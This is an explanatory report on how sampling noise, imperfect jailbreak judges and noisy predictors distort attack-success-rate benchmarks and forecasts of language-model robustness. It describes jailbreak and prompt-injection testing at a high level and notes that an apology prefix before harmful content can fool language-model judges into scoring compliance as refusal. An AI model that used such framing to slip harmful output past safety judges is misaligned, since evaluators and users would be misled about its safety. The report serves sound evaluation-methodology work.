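# How measurement error in safety benchmarks distorts forecasts of robustness progress

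## What a jailbreak score measures and how scores become a trend

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers test models against jailbreaks with benchmarks, standardised tests that usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the benchmark counts the attack as successful. In this report, robustness means resistance under a stated set of requests, attacks and attempts, so a lower ASR on the same set means a more robust model.

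Forecasters and policymakers mostly care about how these scores change over time. If last year's models complied with 40% of requests and this year's with 20%, the fall may reflect better defences, and extending the trend assumes that it does. But a score can also fall because the test changed, and scores on a small test rise and fall by chance. Measurement error is the gap between a score and the quantity it is meant to measure.

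### From harmful requests to a percentage

A benchmark starts with a short list of harmful requests. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put the usual size at 100 to 500 requests and found studies that had cut their list to 100, 50 or 40 to save computing time.

An attack then turns each request into a prompt, perhaps by rewording it, translating it or adding text. The tester sends the prompt to the model and collects a response. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and compliance the next. A judge decides whether each response counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

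Finally, the tester adds up the verdicts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three models on the same 50 requests. One attack against Vicuna succeeded on 17 of the 50, according to one of their judges, for an ASR of 34%. With 50 requests, one changed verdict moves the score by two percentage points.

Studies that report an ASR also differ in how they add up successes. Nguyen and colleagues count requests, so a request is a success if any of the responses the attack produces passes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts attempts, so a request that the testers attack in several ways enters the total several times.

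### Estimand and estimate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from statistics in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The estimand is the quantity a test is supposed to measure, and the estimate is the number the test produces. For a jailbreak benchmark, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds on a harmful request drawn from some wider population. To define it, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population the requests come from, what conditions the attacker works under, and how verdicts on separate attempts combine into one verdict per request. The ASR on a sample of 50 or 200 requests is an estimate of that probability.

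The claim that model A is safer than model B because its ASR is lower is a claim about the estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the comparison is meaningful if two conditions hold.

They call one of these conditions conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands must be comparable. Their analogy is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison valid. Published jailbreak research contains similar comparisons. One earlier study reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and using a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the 31% came from a single response to each request. The difference in the number of attempts could by itself account for much of that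 gap.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must validly measure its own estimand. The choice of requests can undermine this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models had been scored as failing 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. Of the ten requests in the set's political category, they judged that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones raises its ASR without doing anything unsafe. The judge can also make an ASR invalid, for instance by making more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

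### Systematic and random error

A simple equation holds these problems together:

observed ASR = true ASR + systematic error + random error

The true ASR is the estimand. Systematic error is the error that would remain if the tester repeated the same procedure on unlimited requests. Its sources include a lenient judge, a list padded with harmless requests, and a fault in the software that runs the attack. Random error varies between runs as the requests or responses change, and it averages to zero over many runs. More data reduces random error but not systematic error, so a tester who runs 10,000 requests past a bad judge will get a precise but wrong estimate.

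Systematic error can be large. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while varying details that papers often leave out, such as the hidden formatting around each message and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Every version was a good-faith attempt at the same test. Among the versions that kept a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. The choice of judge can matter far more. Nguyen and colleagues found that one family of attacks scored 96.0% when the judge searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that looked for specific, convincing answers.

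### How large the random error is

For random error there is a standard formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. If each request yields a yes or a no, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the long-run average) is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed ASR and n the number of requests. Take an ASR of 20% on 200 requests. The formula gives √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly 14.5% to 25.5%. The table applies the same formula to other cases, as an illustration.

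| Number of requests | Standard error at ASR 5% | at ASR 20% | at ASR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 points | 5.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many requests. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error. Suppose an old model scores 20% and its successor 15%, each on its own sample of 200 requests. The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so two equally robust models would show a gap of five points or more about one time in five.

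In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, typically with no confidence interval. Beyer and colleagues recalculated the key results of a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues on a new defence, and found that the results would have been inconclusive at the usual 5% level if the paper had used only public request sets.

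Beyer and colleagues themselves defend small tests on the grounds that attacks are expensive to run and a big enough effect shows up anyway. That seems right, since a fall from 80% to 20% on 50 requests is more than seven standard errors. But small tests can't reliably detect the five-point and ten-point changes that separate one model release from the next.

How much random error to allow for also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set. Attackers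 aren't limited to the benchmark's requests, so a forecast of robustness needs to use the larger uncertainty.

### Repeated generations and near-duplicate requests

The formula assumes n independent requests with one verdict each. Real tests depart from this in two ways.

One source of measurement error is that models respond inconsistently to the same prompt. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, combined 313 harmful requests with 33 attacks, drew ten responses to each resulting prompt and had a language model score every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five had at least one response scored 0 and another scored 1, and about a quarter had a gap of 0.75 or more between their lowest and highest scores. Larsen (2025), in *The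 Instability of Safety*, found similar inconsistency without any attack. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and the verdict changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing statistical software for such tests, points out that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

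Drawing several responses per request and averaging them helps, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which requests are in the test and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each request. Extra responses shrink only the inconsistency. In Miller's worked example, where success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, two responses per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. (Counting a request as broken if any of its responses succeeds is a different matter, since that changes the estimand.)

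Analysts are wrong to treat every response as a separate request. With 200 requests, ten responses each and an ASR of 20%, the formula applied to 2,000 verdicts gives a standard error of 0.9 points. That would be correct only if every request were equally likely to succeed. If each request instead always succeeded or always failed, the repeated responses would add no information and the standard error would still be 2.8 points. The actual standard error lies between these values, and analysts can estimate it only by measuring how much the success rate varies across requests.

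Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, does not eliminate the problem either. Larsen still found that the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests, probably because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and noise in the judge. Miller advises against using zero temperature because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average score as well as its variance. Beyer and colleagues add that chatbots do not normally run at zero temperature in practice.

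The other departure is that requests resemble each other. If a list contains four phrasings of the same question, a model that refuses one will probably refuse all four, so the tester learns little more than one phrasing would have shown. If the model always treats the four alike, 200 requests made up of 50 such groups carry only as much information as 50 requests, and the standard error at an ASR of 20% is 5.7 points, not 2.8. Miller found that allowing for grouping raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Larsen used a list without near-duplicates for this reason, as did Nguyen and colleagues, although this meant a smaller n.

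### How scores become a trend

Papers already infer trends from such scores. *JailMeter* (2026), which proposes a new judge, tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. It ordered the models by release date and interpreted the newer models' lower ASRs as "suggesting improved safety alignment over time". *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, compared models released from 2023 to 2025 and reported a "qualitative leap" in the recent ones. The best two averaged an ASR of about 17%, although the strongest attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

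A forecaster quantifies this kind of reading with a regression, which fits a line relating an outcome, here the ASR, to a predictor. If the predictor is release date, the slope is the change in ASR in percentage points per year. If it is a score on a test of general capability, the slope shows how robustness changes as models become more capable, which is useful to anyone who already has a capability forecast. This slope needs careful interpretation for less capable models, since *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs because they could not follow complicated jailbreak instructions. A forecaster can also regress each model's ASR on that of the previous generation to estimate how much robustness carries over from one release to the next.

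Trends are usually fitted to only a few data points. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports ASRs for three successive releases on the attacks that all three faced: 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. A line through the first two falls by three percentage points per release. A line fitted to all three, treating the releases as evenly spaced, rises by 1.2 percentage points per release.

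The effect of measurement error on such a line depends on where the error enters. Random error in the outcome leaves the slope right on average but makes it more uncertain, so a real improvement may go unnoticed. Random error in the predictor flattens the slope (attenuation). *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, a paper on nutrition research, notes that with a single noisy predictor the bias is always towards zero. Release dates have almost no random error, whereas capability scores and earlier ASRs have plenty. Systematic error that changes with date is worse, because its slope is added to that of the true ASR. Suppose the true ASR stays at 20% for two years while the systematic error drifts from +5 points to −5. The scores would fall from 25% to 15%, and sending more requests would not correct this. If the true ASR instead rose from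 20% to 30%, the same drift would hide the deterioration by keeping the score at 25% at both ends.

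## How judge errors shrink, shift and invent changes in robustness

A judge can mistakenly flag a harmless response as a jailbreak, or it can miss a real jailbreak. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that it flags. These two rates determine how far a benchmark's score is from the true ASR and how much of a real improvement appears in the score.

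### How the two error rates change the score

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses and 200 of them are real jailbreaks, so the true ASR is 20%. A judge with a TPR of 0.85 flags 170 of those 200. If its FPR is 0.10, it also flags 80 of the 800 harmless responses. The benchmark counts 250 successes and reports 25%. In general,

observed ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for the simple case of one response per request and a judge whose error rates are the same for all responses. It describes the average score, and random error comes on top. Collecting the terms gives a more useful version:

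observed ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true ASR

The score is a linear function of the true ASR. A perfectly robust model, with a true ASR of zero, still scores the FPR, so the FPR is the floor for scores. When the true ASR changes, the score changes by that amount multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which is 0.75 for this judge.

The table applies the same judge to four imaginary generations of a model whose true ASR halves each time.

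| Generation | True ASR | Observed ASR | Share of flagged responses that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 17.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 5% | 13.75% | 69% |

The defences improve at a constant rate, but the observed score falls by 38%, then 30%, then 21%. A forecaster would probably conclude that progress was stalling. Someone who fitted an exponential curve to the scores would estimate that the ASR halves about every two generations, when it actually halves every generation.

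The first row shows why this is easy to overlook. At a true ASR of 40%, the judge misses 60 jailbreaks in every 1,000 responses and wrongly flags 60 harmless responses, so the errors cancel and the measured ASR is also 40%. Anyone who checked only the total against human labels would find nothing wrong. Three generations later, the same judge with the same error rates reports an ASR almost three times the true one.

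Judge errors also make real changes harder to separate from chance. With 200 requests per model and a perfect judge, the measured fall from 10% to 5% has a standard error of 2.6 points. With the imperfect judge, the measured fall is 3.75 points and the standard error is 3.6. The tester would need about 3.4 times as many requests to detect the improvement equally well.

Comparing each model with a reference model scored by the same judge removes only part of the error. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the floor but leaves the difference 25% too small. Dividing one by the other does not cancel the floor. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, grades models by such a ratio, partly to absorb judge error. A model is graded "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is at most half the reference's, and "Good" if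 it is between half and one and a half times the reference's. With the illustrative judge above, a model with a true rate of 5% and a reference with a true rate of 20% have a true ratio of 0.25 but an observed ratio of 0.55, so the model is graded "Good" instead of "Very Good". Maple and colleagues acknowledge that judge error may not cancel evenly in every comparison.

### How large the errors are in practice

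Several researchers have audited judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses from the validation data of HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark with its own trained classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and by majority vote 45% were jailbreaks. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose language models, prompted to act as judges, on the responses. Gao reports each judge's TPR and its precision, the share of flagged responses that are real jailbreaks. The other columns below follow from those figures.

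| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR on the same responses | Share of a true change that would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

All the judges scored the same responses, so the whole spread from 3% to 53% comes from differences between the judges. If a defence cut the true ASR by 20 points, the ASR measured by the classifier would fall by about 16 points, and the ASR measured by the smallest language model would fall by about one. That model's very low FPR doesn't help, because it hardly flags anything. Gao did not tune the prompt for the language models and left frontier models to future work, so the lower rows do not represent the best judges available.

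Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) found the same problem in newer small models in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*. They gave three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters labelled HarmBench responses and asked a plain yes-or-no question about whether each response complied with the request. Qwen 3.5 9B flagged about 1% of the responses and Gemma 4 12B flagged 36%, while human labellers flagged 45%.

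Davis and colleagues propose a judge that depends less on the underlying model, which they call the semantic reconstruction game. A language model sees only the response and writes down the request it seems to answer. A second step produces five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. On the HarmBench responses, this narrowed the range of scores to between 20% and 36%. The method is designed to avoid false positives, but it misses between 29% and 61% of the real jailbreaks, depending on the model. A trend measured this way would therefore show only about a third to two thirds of any true change.

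Davis and colleagues reported that with the yes-or-no judge, the ASR of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model did the judging. But the judging model also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run with different responses. The range therefore combines the judge's effect on scoring with its effect on the attack.

Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six on two sets of human-labelled responses, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so that only their methods differed. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% and 95% of responses, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The developers of JADES and of *JailMeter*, another of the six judges,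 each built one of the datasets, which may favour their own definitions of success, but JADES came first on both. The responses come from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini, so the error rates may not carry over to current ones.

Mu's results also show why accuracy is a poor summary of a judge. In the smaller set, 73 of the 330 responses were jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would be 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard benchmark, was 85.5% accurate. Its precision and TPR imply that it caught 55 of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 30 harmless responses. That gives an ASR of 26%, compared with 23% for JADES and 22% by human labels, so the two judges look almost equally good if only their totals are compared. If the true ASR fell to 5% and the error rates stayed the same, the measured ASR would be about 8% with JADES and about 15% with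 the JailbreakBench judge. Differences in FPR can therefore dominate the score of a strong model even when they hardly matter for a weak one.

The same rubric can also have different error rates in different studies. Mu found that the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how specific and convincing a response is, matched human judgments on 89.5% of the larger set. Davis and colleagues used the same rubric with smaller language models and their own cut-off, and it detected only 13% to 23% of the jailbreaks in the HarmBench data. The datasets also differ, but anyone who reuses a published rubric with a different model should measure the error rates again.

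### Which responses the auditors labelled

The error rates from an audit describe the responses that people labelled, which can differ a lot from those in a benchmark run. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judges perform close to chance when scoring jailbreak attempts. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. To save money on labelling, they first passed all responses through an automated judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, and had people label only those it flagged.

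People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but the counts show that these are swapped.) Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. The HarmBench classifier, which was right 90% of the time on Gao's data, fell as low as 45% on one model's responses to plain requests.

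That near-chance accuracy applies only to the responses that StrongREJECT flagged. These exclude the plain refusals, which make up most of the output in such tests and which almost any judge scores correctly. If StrongREJECT flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, and another judge were right on 55 of those and on 98% of the rest, that judge's overall accuracy would be about 94%. The study's labels can't be used to estimate how many jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had passed as safe. They do give good reason to think that a single StrongREJECT flag was weak evidence of a jailbreak in these tests, since nearly four in five flagged responses were harmless.

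The audit by Maple and colleagues shows what goes wrong when error rates from one mix of responses are applied to scores from another. The team estimated the judge's error rates from a calibration set of 859 human-labelled responses to jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses and missed 16.4% of the violations. If these rates held on the benchmark, then by the formula no model could score below 37.9%. Yet the benchmark's average rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them.

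Both sets of numbers can be correct only if the judge had a far lower false positive rate on the benchmark than on the calibration set. A likely reason is that the calibration set had more borderline responses and fewer plain refusals. The audited rates therefore cannot be used to correct the published scores. The standard Rogan-Gladen correction, which solves the formula for the true ASR, would give −42%.

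A less obvious version of this problem affects the audit in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a comparison of frontier models by the research organisation FAR.AI. Red-teamers labelled 600 responses and found that the judge had an FPR of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%. All the real jailbreaks in the sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For those two models, the team had chosen roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and 28% of the unflagged ones were real jailbreaks. If the judge flagged only 30% of responses in an actual test, and the unflagged ones were similar to those in the audit, it would miss about 40% of the jailbreaks.

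The labels contain errors as well. Timm and colleagues had reviewers recheck all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human labeller disagreed, without showing them either verdict. Of 74 apparent misses, 16 were not jailbreaks, and of 10 apparent false positives, two were real jailbreaks. The review probably improved the labels, but rechecking only disagreements can only make a judge look better, because mistakes the judge and the labeller share go uncorrected.

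The floor also appeared in the audit. Timm and colleagues drew 100 responses at random from each of two more robust models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none was a jailbreak according to the final labels. The judge flagged two of the GPT-5.5 responses and none from Opus. Raw ASRs would have ranked Opus (0%) as more robust than GPT-5.5 (2%) solely because of those two false positives.

### When the errors differ between models or attacks

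The discussion so far applies to a judge with the same error rates on every model. Constant error rates can make real progress look smaller, but they can't create apparent progress where there is none, as long as the TPR is above the FPR. If the error rates differ between models, a newer model can look more robust than an older one even when it isn't.

Suppose two successive models both have a true ASR of 30% and the judge's FPR is 0.05 on both. The older model complies bluntly, and the judge catches 95% of its jailbreaks. The newer one wraps the same harmful content in warnings, and the judge catches only 70%. The observed ASR falls from 32% to 24.5%, although neither model is safer than the other.

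For two models with the same true ASR, the false difference is

true ASR × change in TPR + (1 − true ASR) × change in FPR

Because of the weights in this expression, the effect of each type of judge error depends on the true ASR. At a true ASR of 30%, a 25-point fall in TPR lowers the score by 7.5 points. At 5%, the same fall lowers it by only 1.25 points, while a 5-point rise in FPR adds 4.75. As models become more robust, forecasters should worry less about missed jailbreaks and more about increases in the judge's FPR.

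Changes in a judge's error rates can also hide real progress. If the true ASR halves from 20% to 10% while the judge's FPR rises from 5% to 14% and its TPR stays at 85%, the measured ASR is 21% both times.

Checking that a judge is equally accurate on both models does not rule out a false difference between their scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true ASR of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge scores one system at 46% and the other at 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The 14-point gap arises because the judge's mistakes are mostly missed jailbreaks on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

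Gao's experiments suggest one way a change in style could lower the TPR. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added a one-sentence refusal at the start, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The three language-model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. Two people later checked 80 responses on which a judge had changed its verdict after this or similar edits, and after discussion of five disagreements, all 80 still counted as harmful. A developer whose new model opens with an apology before complying could therefore report a large fall in ASR without any improvement in safety. Because Gao's edits were artificial, they don't show how often current models do this.

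There are also examples from ordinary testing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours often led both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge to wrongly report a jailbreak, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more robust. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, which can produce confused responses that a judge mistakes for compliance. This raises the FPR for those attacks in particular, so adding them to a benchmark or dropping them also changes its judge's error rates.

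A change in a single domain is harder to interpret. Using attacks an expert had assembled, Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that worked on at least 75% of their biology requests against Grok 4.3 and none that did against its successor, Grok 4.5. They audited their judge only on Grok 4.3, where it missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks, its worst rate in any domain. A modestly lower TPR on Grok 4.5 could push a working jailbreak below the 75% threshold. But the number of successful jailbreaks in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose, and a general change in Grok's style would probably have lowered those counts too. A real improvement in the biology safeguards therefore seems more likely.

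Researchers can test whether judge errors distort a comparison by labelling some responses from each group. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports such a check for four versions of an experiment on image-based jailbreaks. An annotator labelled 250 responses, with extra responses taken from near the judge's cut-off, where mistakes are most likely. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would raise the ASR by 7.2 points in one version and lower it by 3.4 in another, changing the gap between them by more than ten points. None of the main rankings changed, which was enough for the paper's conclusions, but the change in the gap matters to a forecaster who needs the size of a difference.

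### How false positives add up over many attempts

Many benchmarks give the attacker an attempt budget, a number of tries per harmful request, and count the request as broken if the judge flags any of the responses. A tiny FPR can then become a large error. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n attempts is

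1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

A model that never complied would therefore have a measured ASR of about 5% on a benchmark with 10 attempts, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000.

A judge's mistakes are rarely independent in practice. If the judge errs on the same few requests every time, repeated attempts add few new false positives, and in the extreme case the error stays at 0.5%. The true figure is somewhere between 0.5% and the figure for independent mistakes, and testers can estimate it only by having people label repeated responses to the same requests.

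Missed jailbreaks, by contrast, matter less as attempts increase. If its errors are independent, a judge that misses 24% of jailbreaks will miss three successful responses to the same request only about 1% of the time. With large attempt budgets, judge errors therefore push the score upwards. Suppose that defences cut the share of requests that attackers can actually break within 100 attempts from 60% to 10%, and that the judge catches all of those. With the 39% floor, the benchmark score would fall from 76% to 45%. If testers had also raised the attempt budget in the meantime, the floor would have risen and could have hidden even more of the improvement.

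Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect in an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in their experiments. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. This adjustment is rough because it assumes the judge flagged only one response per broken request, and it does not add back any missed jailbreaks. Still, it shows that an attack may appear stronger just because it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

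The problem gets worse when an attack uses a judge's scores to decide which prompts to keep. The search then selects for responses with high scores, including harmless ones that the judge wrongly scores as harmful, so the FPR on the selected responses may be well above the rate in an ordinary audit. Schwinn and colleagues found that people did not rate flagged responses from later stages of such searches as more harmful than those from earlier stages.

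They advise collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real jailbreaks, as in their data overall, then after one flag there is a 22% chance that the model really complied. Ten flags would raise the chance that at least one is real to about 92% if the judge's errors were independent, and by less if the judge repeats the same mistake.

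## How noisy predictors flatten trends and correlations

A judge with constant error rates shrinks differences between models because it compresses the scale of the scores. Even with a perfect judge, random noise in the predictor can shrink an estimated relationship, an effect called attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that errors in measuring two abilities make the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Statisticians later worked out the equivalent result for regression slopes, under the name errors-in-variables.

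### Why the slope shrinks

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much the ASR falls as models become more capable. Each model has a true capability x, and

ASR = a + bx + e

where b is the true slope and e covers everything else that affects the ASR. The forecaster can't observe x, only a benchmark score w = x + u, where u is random noise.

The usual regression method, least squares, divides the covariance of the predictor and the outcome (how much they vary together) by the variance of the predictor. If the noise is unrelated to x and e, it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at b × var(x). But it does add to the variance of the predictor, which grows from var(x) to var(x) + var(u). With plenty of data, the result is

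estimated slope = b × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)) = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Suppose true capabilities have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances are then 100 and 25, so the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. If each extra point of capability really lowers the ASR by 0.5 points, the regression will show a drop of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 points.

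The models with the highest scores tend to be capable, but measurement error also tends to have raised their scores. Their true capabilities are closer to average than their scores are, so their ASRs are closer to average than the true slope would predict from those scores.

Reliability also depends on which models the forecaster compares. If the true capabilities of frontier models have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same test with the same noise has a reliability of 0.5, and the slope falls to 0.25. A forecaster who compares only frontier models will therefore see a flatter line, even if the true relationship is the same.

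The derivation assumes a straight-line relationship, a single predictor, and noise unrelated to the model's true capability, its true ASR or the error in its measured ASR. A constant error, such as scoring every model 5 points too high, does not change the slope.

For correlations, noise in either variable matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

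### Why a trend over time is different

Forecasters know release dates exactly, so noise in the ASR scatters the points around a straight-line trend over time but does not flatten the trend. The scatter lowers R², the share of the variation in ASR that the line accounts for, so a low R² is poor evidence that progress is slow.

The slope can still be very uncertain. Suppose eight models come out at three-month intervals, testers give each one 200 requests, and the true ASR falls by three points a year from about 20%. Sampling noise alone gives the slope a standard error of about 1.7 points a year. A forecaster testing at the usual 5% level would miss the improvement about 60% of the time.

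### How long a lead in robustness lasts

Among noisy predictors, the previous generation's ASR needs particular care, because forecasters may apply its estimated coefficient repeatedly to forecast several generations ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer whose model is more robust than average keeps 90% of its lead in each new generation, and that the ASRs have a reliability of 0.6. A 200-request benchmark would have about that reliability if scores averaged 20% and varied between developers with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Regressing each model's ASR on its predecessor's would then give an estimated persistence of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

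A developer loses half its lead in 1.1 generations if persistence is 0.54, and in 6.6 generations if it is 0.9. A forecaster who used 0.54 when the true persistence was 0.9 would expect most of the lead to disappear quickly, when it would last for years.

The estimate of 0.54 is still the right number for predicting one generation ahead from a noisy score. If a developer has a measured lead of 10 points, on average about 4 of those points are noise. The true lead is about 6, and 90% of that is 5.4. Multiplying by 0.54 again for the generation after is a mistake because it removes the noise a second time.

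| Generations ahead | Forecast lead if 0.54 is applied each time | Forecast lead if the noise is removed once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |

A forecaster with data on three generations can check for this. Regressing the third generation's ASR on the first's should give a slope of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49. If the true persistence were 0.54, the slope would be 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.29. The check needs scores from many developers, and it works only if the noise in one generation's scores is unrelated to the noise in the next.

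### How researchers estimate reliability

To correct for attenuation, a forecaster needs to know the reliability, and can estimate it by measuring the same models twice. If the two tests capture the same true scores and have independent noise of equal size, the correlation between them equals the reliability.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough version of this in *INFUSE*. They tested 19 models as agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions hidden in the files and other material that an agent reads. A language-model judge and automatic checks for concrete signs of compromise, such as altered credentials, each scored every run. The two sets of ASRs have a correlation of 0.83 across the models. The reliability is probably lower, because both scores come from the same runs and share any noise from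 the choice of tasks and attacks.

Another approach is to split the noise by source. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this for agent benchmarks, where scores depend partly on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Their formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

where n is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. M is the variance of true differences between models. T is the variance that arises because models do better on some tasks than others, S is the equivalent for scaffolds, and R is the remaining noise. Adding tasks reduces the terms with T and R but does nothing about S.

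Hardy and colleagues estimated that nine benchmarks measure models with reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise these reliabilities by at most 0.10, and would raise the lowest only to 0.153. A regression that measured capability with the least reliable benchmark would show roughly 15% of the true slope. This figure is approximate because the study estimated reliability on a transformed scale, and the actual scores were less reliable than the rankings. The same nine benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, more reliably, at 0.935 to 0.994.

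The study also shows attenuation in practice. Hardy and colleagues summarised each model's results as a plain average of its benchmark scores and as an estimate that adjusts for noise from tasks and scaffolds, then compared both with four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.46 for the plain average and 0.79 for the adjusted estimate. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the adjusted estimate had the higher correlation on all four benchmarks.

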